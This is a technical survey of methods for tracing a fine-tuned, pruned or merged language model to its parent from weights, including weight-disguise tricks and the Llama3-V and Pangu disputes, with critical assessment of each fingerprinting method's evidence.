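# Tracing a fine-tuned or merged language model to its parent: evidence from weights, activations, circuits and outputs

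## How models are derived from other models, and what a claim of descent says

Model lineage is the chain of derivations that connects a language model to the earlier models its weights came from. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes; a mid-sized model has about seven billion of them. Training them from scratch is expensive, so many developers take a model that someone else has released (the parent) and make a new one (the child) by training it further, compressing it or merging it with others. The child can inherit its parent's licence terms, biases and security flaws, whether or not its developer names the parent. An independent model starts from its own random numbers and takes no weights from the model it is being compared with.

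### The gap in the records

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, lets uploaders name a base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that over 60% of the models there have no documentation at all and that fewer than 30% name a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which describes an open-source lineage checker, cite the same group as finding that over 60% of models document no parentage, but by the group's own count that share is above 70%. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found a similar share. They collected 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and could extract a parent for 750,495 of them, or 29%.

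An empty field does not prove a hidden parent, because some of the other 1.8 million models were trained from scratch. A filled field is not a complete record either. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that uploaders leave more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse blank. They use classifiers to predict the missing entries from the repository's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This helps fill in records in bulk, but an uploader who wants to hide a parent can edit the tags and many of the settings as easily as the field itself.

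Similarities to another model discredited the public account of Llama3-V's origin. On 29 May 2024 a team that included two Stanford undergraduates claimed that $500 was enough to train Llama3-V, a model for images and text that they said surpassed GPT-4V, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Users soon noticed that its code and structure matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, with some variables renamed. Its tokenizer, which splits text into units, also contained special symbols that the MiniCPM developers had newly defined.

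The MiniCPM developers then ran their own tests and posted the results in a Hugging Face discussion that a user had opened to accuse the Llama3-V team of theft. The Llama3-V weights ran on MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed. The developers also gave several models about a thousand images of ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, from a collection they had annotated themselves and never released. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers on 87% of the images, while no other pair of models had any answers in common. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and the two models shared 182 of them.

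These findings differ in strength as evidence. Shared code and a shared tokenizer show that somebody copied software, but they could still have trained new weights. Weights that load into another model's code show that the matrices have the same shapes. The bamboo characters are much stronger evidence, because there was no public data from which an independent model could learn them. Training on MiniCPM's answers could in principle produce the same overlap, but MiniCPM's developers also found that a copy of their model with noise added gave nearly the same results as Llama3-V. The two students apologised and withdrew the model. Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, quotes their admission that "our architecture is very similar", and their apology attributed the code to the third member of the team. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that such investigations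 are improvised each time, as in the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE.

### What a language model consists of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. An embedding matrix maps each token to a starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b). Each layer adds its result to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

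A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to turn the residual-stream vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key sets how much of the other position's value the head brings over, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

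$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry alone. The entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Any vector that the model computes along the way is an activation. Weights stay the same whatever the input; activations change with every input.

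The architecture is the arrangement and size of all these matrices, but not the numbers in them. It is poor evidence of copying. Cisco notes in the announcement of its Model Provenance Kit tool that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration file does not show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them independently.

### What each operation does to the weights

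A crude way to compare the operations is to write out the corresponding weights of two models as two long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them. Identical weights give 1, and Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.003 for two unrelated models of the same shape.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training from the parent's weights on example prompts with the desired responses. It can change every weight, usually by very little. For example, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, report a cosine of 0.9986 between Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Reinforcement learning also starts from the parent's weights, but it scores the model's own responses and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

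LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, $W' = W + UV$, where $U$ is tall and thin and $V$ is short and wide. Together, $U$ and $V$ have far fewer parameters than $W$. A developer can publish the correction as a separate adapter file or add it permanently to the weights. Adapters were the most common kind of child in the network of derivations that Wei and colleagues built, which had 270,177 adapters and 243,502 fine-tuned models.

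Continued pretraining resumes the original task of predicting the next token on a large new body of text, and can change the weights substantially. Wang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.51 between Llama-2-7b and Llemma 7B, a descendant trained further on mathematical text.

Basic quantization rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, and involves no new learning. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original, it still scored 0.998. Pruning either sets individual weights to zero or removes whole neurons, heads or layers. Removal changes the shapes of the matrices, so the entries of parent and child no longer line up. Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0 between Sheared-Llama and Llama-2-7b, even though Sheared-Llama was made by pruning Llama-2-7b.

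Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It does not require copying weights, and the student may have a different architecture.

### Merging

A merge combines the weights of several models, usually children of one base model, matrix by matrix and without further training. The simplest recipe is a weighted average,

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i W_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

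Task arithmetic works with task vectors, the differences between each fine-tuned model's weights and those of the base $B$. It adds scaled task vectors to the base:

$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B).$$

Multiplying out gives $(1-\sum_i\lambda_i)B + \sum_i \lambda_i W_i$, which is again a combination whose coefficients sum to one, now including the base $B$.

Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) mixes two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

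$$W = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. For two fine-tunes of one base the arc hardly bends. At a cosine of 0.99, an equal mix gives each parent a coefficient of about 0.501 instead of 0.5.

TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, chooses for each weight the sign that dominates across the models, and averages the entries that have that sign. DARE sets a random fraction $p$ of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. The developer then merges the resulting vectors with another method.

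Bin Adil and Aamir argue that all these merging methods are linear or nearly so, and that TIES and DARE are linear on average, though not for individual weights. For DARE, this follows from the rescaling. The claim is less exact for TIES, because trimming and choosing signs don't produce random errors that cancel out. Only 14,455 of the roughly 685,000 models in Wei and colleagues' network are merges, but merging allows a model to have several parents, and a parent can itself be a merge.

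### What counts as descent

One model descends from another if someone loaded the parent's weights and an unbroken series of operations on those weights led to the child. Had the parent's weights been different, the child's would have been too. Descent is a yes-or-no fact, unlike resemblance, which comes in degrees. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the fact of derivation from a fingerprint, a measurable property that serves as evidence for it.

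Published definitions mostly agree on what counts as descent. Under the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions from Cisco, two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Exact copying, training from a saved set of weights, and mechanical changes such as quantization and merging all create links, and links carry over from one generation to the next. Eight kinds of similarity do not count, including a shared tokenizer and a shared random seed. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B belong to the same family but are not linked, because they come from separate training runs. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, followed a similar rule. They counted a model as derived if it took another model's weights and then underwent more training, quantization or merging, but not if it only shared the other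 model's architecture or code.

The two definitions disagree about distillation. Under the Constitution, formal distillation is "indirect descent" and creates a link. The annotators' rule does not mention distillation, and a student that takes no weights from its teacher does not meet it. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation, because student and teacher share no weights. Cisco's own Model Provenance Kit, which relies on weights, misjudged four of 111 test pairs, and the company's explanation of the failures includes the distillation of a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers and half the width. Under Cisco's definition the tool missed a link between those two models, but under the annotators' rule there was no link if the student started from fresh weights.

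Cisco's position has a second difficulty. Chang and colleagues state that formal distillation creates a provenance link while training on synthetic data alone does not. But Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that distilling a language model usually means training the student on text the teacher generated. Two developers could therefore follow nearly the same procedure, and only one of their models would have a provenance link to the teacher. A definition that requires inherited weights is easier to apply. Under that definition, a child has its parent's weights somewhere in its history, and a distilled student has a teacher instead of a parent.

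### Five cases

Any proposed test of descent has to cope with at least five situations.

- A fine-tuned child, such as Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which descends from Llama-2-7b. The architecture is unchanged and the weights have barely moved, so a method that misses this pair is of little use.
- A merged child, such as NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a slerp of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. Its author published the mixing proportions, which vary from layer to layer. It has two parents and one common ancestor behind them.
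- An independently trained model of the same architecture, such as OpenLLaMA next to Llama. OpenLLaMA has Llama's architecture and tokenizer, but its developers trained it from scratch, and the correct verdict is that neither model descends from the other.
- A distilled student with fresh weights, which may resemble its teacher closely in what it writes and not at all in its weights.
- A disguised child, whose maker has altered the weights so that they look unfamiliar while the model still computes the same function.

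A model can belong to more than one of these groups. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a child of a Qwen model and a student of DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from it, and Chang and colleagues classified NVIDIA's model as Qwen because its weights came from Qwen.

The disguise works because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take the MLP above and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^\top$. Since $\sigma$ acts on each entry alone, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the reordering cancels:

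$$W_{\text{out}}P^\top \sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

A reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing its output. For example, one can multiply an attention head's queries by a constant and divide its keys by the same constant. When Wang and colleagues applied a rescaling and a reordering to copies of Llama-2-7b, the cosine similarity between the copies' weights and the original's fell to 0.60 and 0.39, although the copies behave identically to the original. Llemma, an openly acknowledged descendant, has a similarity of 0.51. An intermediate similarity therefore cannot distinguish a disguised copy from a model that was honestly trained for a long time.

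### Testing a claim

A test of descent scores a suspect model against a candidate parent. The null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the suspect is independent of the candidate. The tester sets a threshold for rejecting it based on the scores of pairs known to be independent. An independent pair that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of independent pairs that score above it.

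AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The value depends heavily on which independent pairs the tester picks. Hard negatives are independent pairs that look related, and the standard example is OpenLLaMA and Llama. Any method will look more accurate than it is on a benchmark without hard negatives.

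Bin Adil and Aamir report an AUROC of 1.0 for modelDNA on 13 true pairs and 107 negatives, with no false positives at their threshold. They call the negatives hard, but all of them pair models from different families, and the same eight candidate parents recur throughout. Even if the 107 comparisons were separate trials, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 3%. If none of the 1.8 million Hugging Face models without a recorded parent actually had one, a scan with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly identify about 18,000 of them as derived. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst failure of a lineage tool, and they accept more missed children to avoid it.

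The fingerprint behind the score can be intrinsic or planted. An intrinsic fingerprint arises from ordinary training, so anyone can look for it in a model that is already public. A planted fingerprint, or key, is a secret prompt and response that the owner trains into the model before release. If a suspect model gives the secret response to the secret prompt, that is a strong sign of descent, but this test works only if the parent's owner planted a key.

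What the tester can measure also depends on access. A tester who has the weights can compare them directly and run the model to obtain every activation and logit. Some services return logits, or only the highest few, without releasing the weights. Often the tester gets only text, and Wang and colleagues warn that output-based methods are sensitive to sampling randomness and paraphrase. Access can differ between the two models being compared. Shi, Zheng and colleagues, in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, study the case where the student's weights are public and the teacher is reachable only through a paid or public interface. In other cases, the parent's weights are public and the derived model's are not. Cisco cites Composer 2, which the software company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, a model with public weights. Customers can reach Composer 2 only through Cursor's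 product.

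## Comparing weights directly

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour while barely changing most of its weights. It starts from weights that already predict text well, and it usually involves far less data than the original training run. Meta pretrained Llama-2-7b on about 2 trillion tokens. The models derived from it that were tested in *REEF* (2024), a paper on comparing activations, were trained on a further 5 million to 700 billion tokens. Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *HuRef* that the direction of a model's weights, taken as one long vector, settles during pretraining and barely changes during continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

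Wang and colleagues explain this with singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, whom they cite, compared the singular values of pretrained language models with those of random matrices in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024). The models' largest singular values were far outside the random range, and removing them badly damaged the models' predictions. Fine-tuning mainly affected directions with small singular values.

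### Cosine similarity

For two models with flattened weights $a$ and $b$, the cosine is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

If training adds a change that is perpendicular to the parent's weight vector and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the parent and the trained model is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Under this assumption, the score of 0.9986 between Llama-2-7b and Vicuna corresponds to a change about 5% as long as the parent's vector, and Llemma's score of 0.51 corresponds to a change 1.7 times as long. Llemma was trained on an extra 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as Llama-2-7b's pretraining used.

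Independent models score low because nothing ties the 17th neuron of one model to the 17th neuron of another. The unrelated pair that Bin Adil and Aamir compared therefore scored only 0.003, against 0.998 for the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B. Unrelated models can score higher, though. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measured 0.14 between Llama-2-7b and Llama-3.1-8B and 0.27 between Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B. Two random vectors with seven billion entries would score about 0.00001. One likely reason real models score higher than random vectors is that some weights, such as the scaling factors in the normalization steps between layers, are mostly positive in every model, which raises the cosine.

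Ordinary derived models are still easy to match to their parents. In the same experiments, three models trained with reinforcement learning scored at least 0.99 against their parents, and Chinese-LLaMA-2, which has an enlarged vocabulary, scored 0.93 against Llama-2-7b. Cosine similarity is less reliable for identifying how a model was derived. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune, but its weights changed so little (a cosine of 0.9998) that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labelled it a quantized copy.

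Changes of shape are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues found that the pruned Sheared-Llama models scored 0, and that Camelidae-8x7B had a cosine of 0.02 with its parent, Llama-2-7b. Camelidae was made by converting its parent into a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

### Standard-deviation curves and the Pangu dispute

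Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a measure that does not need the weights to line up. They publish as the "Honest AGI Community". For each layer $l$ and each type $M$ of attention matrix (query, key, value and output), they compute the standard deviation $\sigma_l^M$ of all the entries. This gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. The score for each type is the correlation between the curves of models $A$ and $B$:

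$$\rho^M = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{(\sigma_{l,A}^M - \mu_A)(\sigma_{l,B}^M - \mu_B)}{s_A\, s_B},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. If the models differ in depth, they stretch the shorter curve by interpolation. They chose attention matrices because a developer who converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a process known as upcycling, replaces the MLPs and can leave the attention matrices alone.

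Yoon and colleagues checked the measure on models with known parents. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B and NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of it were almost identical. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which its developers openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, also had curves much like its parent's.

In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues compared Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from Huawei, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The MLP curves also matched closely, but those of Qwen2.5-14B differed from those of Qwen2-57B-A14B, Alibaba's own mixture-of-experts model. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B and misdescribed the model's origin in its technical report.

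Huawei denied it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the repository with the analysis then went offline, and the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They add that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days until it appeared next to the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

That background is not conclusive, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Qwen models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so a shared recipe can apparently produce a correlation almost as high as Pangu's. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Any two curves that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly, whatever their origin. Yoon and colleagues set no threshold and estimated no false-positive rate, and they acknowledge that the method may not work for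 models with fewer than a billion parameters.

The known upcycled pair supports their reading by showing that the curves can survive such a conversion, but it doesn't show how often an independent model would match by chance. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, far more than any child in the REEF tests received in further training. Either Pangu is a child of Qwen2.5-14B and the curves survived this much further training, or the curves can match without inheritance.

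### When different weights compute the same function

Consider a tiny MLP with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1, 3)$ the neurons take the values 2 and 3, and the output is $(5, 6)$. Now swap the two neurons, which means swapping the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$:

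$$W'_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons now take the values 3 and 2, and the output is still $(5, 6)$. The output is also unchanged for every other input. But the two flattened weight vectors, $(2,0,0,1,1,1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,2,0,1,1,2,0)$, have a dot product of 2 and a squared length of 11 each, so their cosine similarity is only 0.18.

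In a real model with thousands of neurons per layer, randomly reordering the neurons reduces the cosine similarity between matching weight matrices to almost zero. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the MLP neurons of Llama-2-7b, the cosine for the affected matrices fell from 1 to 0.00. Reordering takes almost no effort and can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, the standard converter that prepares Llama-type models for the llama.cpp program reorders rows of the query and key matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse that step before comparing the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with its parent.

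Reordering entries does not change their standard deviation, so it leaves the curves of Yoon and colleagues intact. Bin Adil and Aamir list these curves among the signals that reordering defeats, which is too pessimistic for a plain reordering. The curves are more vulnerable to rescaling. Someone can bend both into almost any shape by scaling each layer's queries up and its keys down by the same constant, with a different constant for each layer. The normalization in the correlation formula cancels only a constant shared by all layers.

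### Singular values

Reordering also leaves singular values unchanged. In the example above, $W_{\text{in}}$ has singular values 2 and 1 before and after the swap. But rescaling changes them, so multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 keeps the function the same while changing the singular values of $W_{\text{in}}$ to 20 and 1.

Wang and colleagues get around this by using products of matrices in which the disguise cancels. Suppose someone replaces $W_Q$ with $PW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(P^\top)^{-1}W_K$, for an invertible matrix $P$ that mixes the query and key vectors without changing their dot products. Then

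$$(PW_Q)^\top (P^\top)^{-1}W_K = W_Q^\top P^\top (P^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The corresponding disguise of the values leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. The GhostSpec method computes the singular values of both products in every layer, keeps the largest, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between two models. If the models differ in depth, it pairs their layers in order so that the total distance, including a penalty for each skipped layer, is as small as possible. It then converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1.

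The disguised copies of Llama-2-7b, whose cosines had dropped to 0.60 and 0.39, scored 0.976 with GhostSpec, the same as Vicuna. Llemma scored 0.953 and Camelidae 0.976, and the two Sheared-Llama models scored 0.889 and 0.905. Across 55 pairs, the best version reached an F1 score of 0.987, where F1 accounts for both missed children and false positives. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those same pairs, so accuracy on new pairs could be lower.

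Zhang and colleagues summarize each matrix with a single number that describes how quickly its largest singular values fall off. If $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$ are the squared singular values in ascending order, this number is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})}, \qquad k = n/2.$$

$\alpha$ depends only on ratios, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change it, but scaling individual neurons by different amounts, as in the example with 20 and 1, still does. The researchers compute $\alpha$ for seven kinds of matrix in every layer and rank the layers by it. They then average the rank correlations between two models. When they assigned 128 derived models to one of eight possible parents, the best match was right for 126 of them (98.44%). The errors mostly involved versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B. This test always picks one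 of the eight, so it does not show whether the measure would reject a model that descends from none of them.

The scores that Zhang and colleagues obtained against Llama-2-7b show why that matters.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7b | Relation | Cosine | GhostSpec | Spectral shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5 | child | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7b | child | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
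| Llama-2-7b with 70% of weights pruned | child | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| OpenLLaMA-7b | independent | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Llama-7b (first generation) | independent | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Both spectral measures rank some independent models above some real children. No threshold on the GhostSpec column would accept Chinese-LLaMA-2 and reject OpenLLaMA. Wang and colleagues report better results partly because the unrelated models they name, such as Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, include neither OpenLLaMA nor the first Llama. The October 2026 preprint *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* has the same gap, since the two models in each unrelated pair it lists come from different families.

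Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, but not in which directions. Two independent models with the same architecture and similar training can therefore have nearly the same singular values even though their weights are unrelated.

Both groups also examined Pangu. GhostSpec ranked Qwen2.5-14B and its fine-tune OpenMath-Nemotron-14B as the closest matches, but Wang and colleagues wrote that confirming a link would take further evidence. Zhang and colleagues' measure gave 0.91 when comparing Pangu with Qwen2.5-14B, 0.30 with the older Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 with Llama-2-13b. They describe Pangu as derived from Qwen2.5-14B, although their measure also gave 0.92 for Llama and Llama-2, which are independent of each other.

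The spectral results also overlap with the standard-deviation curves. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which determines the standard deviation when the mean is close to zero. The three analyses that point to Qwen2.5-14B are therefore weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. Together they make a connection plausible, but none of them compares the two models' weights direction by direction, the kind of comparison that separates OpenLLaMA from Llama-2 most clearly.

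### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, a preprint from August, keep the directions and still cancel the disguise. They multiply the MLP's two matrices to get $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. In the worked example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

for the original weights, for the reordered weights and for the weights scaled by 10. Each row and each column of $M$ stands for a coordinate of the residual stream, so the diagonal shows how each coordinate affects itself.

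Training makes the diagonal unusually strong in any model with a residual stream, related or not. A test based on the diagonal alone had an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the shared part:

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\, I,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example the trace is 4 and $d$ is 2, so subtracting leaves a single 1 in the top right corner. The lineage score is the cosine between the $R$ matrices of two models, averaged over matched layers.

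Llama-2-7b's chat version scored 0.995 against its parent, and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.336. Seven independent models with the same layer sizes scored close to zero. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven scores were below 0.00005 in absolute value, but their results give 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7b. CodeLlama's score is still about 800 times higher, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds that of every independent model tested. By their formula, a test with seven independent models guarantees only a p-value of at most 1/8.

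They then shuffled the MLP neurons of official instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. This cut the ordinary cosine similarity by more than 93% for every model but changed their score by less than one ten-millionth. In a separate test on small GPT-2-type models, distilled students scored about 0.002, the same as independent models. Pruned children scored at least 0.855, even with 70% of their weights removed. That test used only eight original models, three of them in the evaluation.

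The method needs two models of the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which one descends from the other. Training can also remove the signal. On a set of very small networks, an attack that lowered performance by 1.5% reduced a child's signal to the level of independent models, and one that lowered performance by 12% kept it there reliably. It is unknown whether the performance loss would be as small for a full-size language model.

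Another way to evade Thakur and Khoury's score, which they do not rule out, is to reorder the coordinates of the residual stream. They note that rotating the residual stream would destroy the score, but they argue that this would also break real models, because the normalization steps have a separate learned scaling factor for each coordinate. Reordering is a special kind of rotation that does not break the model, because the scaling factors and every other matrix can be reordered in the same way, which leaves the function unchanged. The entries of $M$ then move to new positions, and comparing them one by one gives a cosine near zero.

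### Matching before scoring

AWM (Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint) undoes this kind of reordering before it compares anything. Boyi Zeng, the first author of HuRef, and four others presented it at ICLR (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). According to Papernotes' summary of *AWM*, the method starts with the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream. If two models share their tokens, the rows correspond, so the columns can be compared even if someone has shuffled them or flipped their signs.

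Finding the best one-to-one pairing of the columns is a linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve quickly even for thousands of columns. After reordering the coordinates to match, AWM compares the query and key matrices using a version of CKA (centered kernel alignment), a similarity score unaffected by rotations.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified all of them correctly. The related pairs covered supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, upcycling and adding image or other inputs. One comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. This is the best published result among the weight comparisons here. AWM also keeps information about directions, which the spectral measures discard.

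The tests covered continued pretraining only up to 5.5 trillion tokens, according to Papernotes, which is less than half of what Huawei reports for Pangu. The matching step also depends on the embedding matrix. Yoon and colleagues noticed that Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's and guessed that Pangu's developers had started the embeddings of unmatched tokens from random values. If a developer did that for every token, the matching step would have nothing to match.

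### A combined test on public models

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA combines several of these measures so that anyone can check a model on Hugging Face without downloading all of it. It reads about 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a full 7B model. The positions it samples depend only on a matrix's role, layer and size, so two models with matching shapes are sampled at the same places. It uses these samples to compute standard-deviation curves, the cosine, singular values and a comparison of the normalization and bias weights. A logistic model turns the results into a probability that one model descends from the other. The same samples can also be used to estimate the proportions in a merge.

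If a measure is unavailable, the tool fills in the average value for unrelated pairs, so that a missing measurement does not look like evidence. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and reports the evidence as inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90.

modelDNA made no errors on the benchmark of 13 true and 107 negative pairs. The lowest probability it assigned to a true pair was 0.943, for Google's gemma-2b-it, and the highest it assigned to a negative pair was 0.660. It ranked the true parent first in all 13 cases. The gap between true and negative pairs is encouraging, but Bin Adil and Aamir are independent researchers, their report is a preprint, and they fitted the logistic model on artificial examples. They advise trusting the ranking more than the exact probabilities.

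They left two known children out of the scored test because they expected the tool to abstain on them. One was a copy of a model compressed to 4 bits in a format that modelDNA cannot unpack. The tool still ranked the right parent first, using the measures it could compute. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. modelDNA found no match because it compares layers at the same position and stops when the layer counts differ.

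Other methods can handle added and removed layers. With its alignment step, GhostSpec scored Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B, an enlarged child of Mistral-7B, at 0.976. Zhang and colleagues used a similar step to compare Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The best alignment skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model, the same layers that an earlier study had identified from the models' activations.

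## Finding a merged model's parents and the direction of descent

A similarity score between two models is the same in both directions, so a high score doesn't show which one is the child. It also compares a suspect model with only one candidate parent at a time, whereas a merged model has several. Weights often show how a merged model was made, but they are less informative about which model descends from which.

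### Reading a merge's proportions from its weights

Merging is linear or nearly linear, so a merged model's weight vector $y$ is roughly a mixture $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ of its parents' vectors $x_i$, and the task is to find the $\alpha_i$. Bin Adil and Aamir do this with modelDNA's samples, whose entries correspond between models of the same shape and so mix in the same proportions as the full weights. This gives them about 500,000 numbers for each type of matrix from which to estimate only a few unknowns.

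The obvious method is ordinary least squares, which picks the $\alpha_i$ that bring the mixture closest to $y$. It works badly because the parents of a merge usually share a base $b$. Write each candidate as $x_i = b + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is its task vector. Then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\Big)\, b + \sum_i \alpha_i \delta_i .$$

The term with $b$ is far larger than the rest. It determines the sum of the $\alpha_i$, but only the small task vectors show how that sum divides among the parents. If two parents have equal length and a cosine of 0.99, the difference between them is only 14% as long as either one, so replacing one with the other barely changes the mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the weights that ordinary regression returns here as noise.

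Suppose each model has just two weights. The base is $(10, 10)$ and its two fine-tunes are $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.995. A merge of 60% of the first fine-tune and 40% of the second is $(10.6, 10.4)$. With all three models as candidates, least squares has no unique solution, because 0.2 times the first fine-tune plus 0.84 times the base fits the merge as exactly as the true recipe does.

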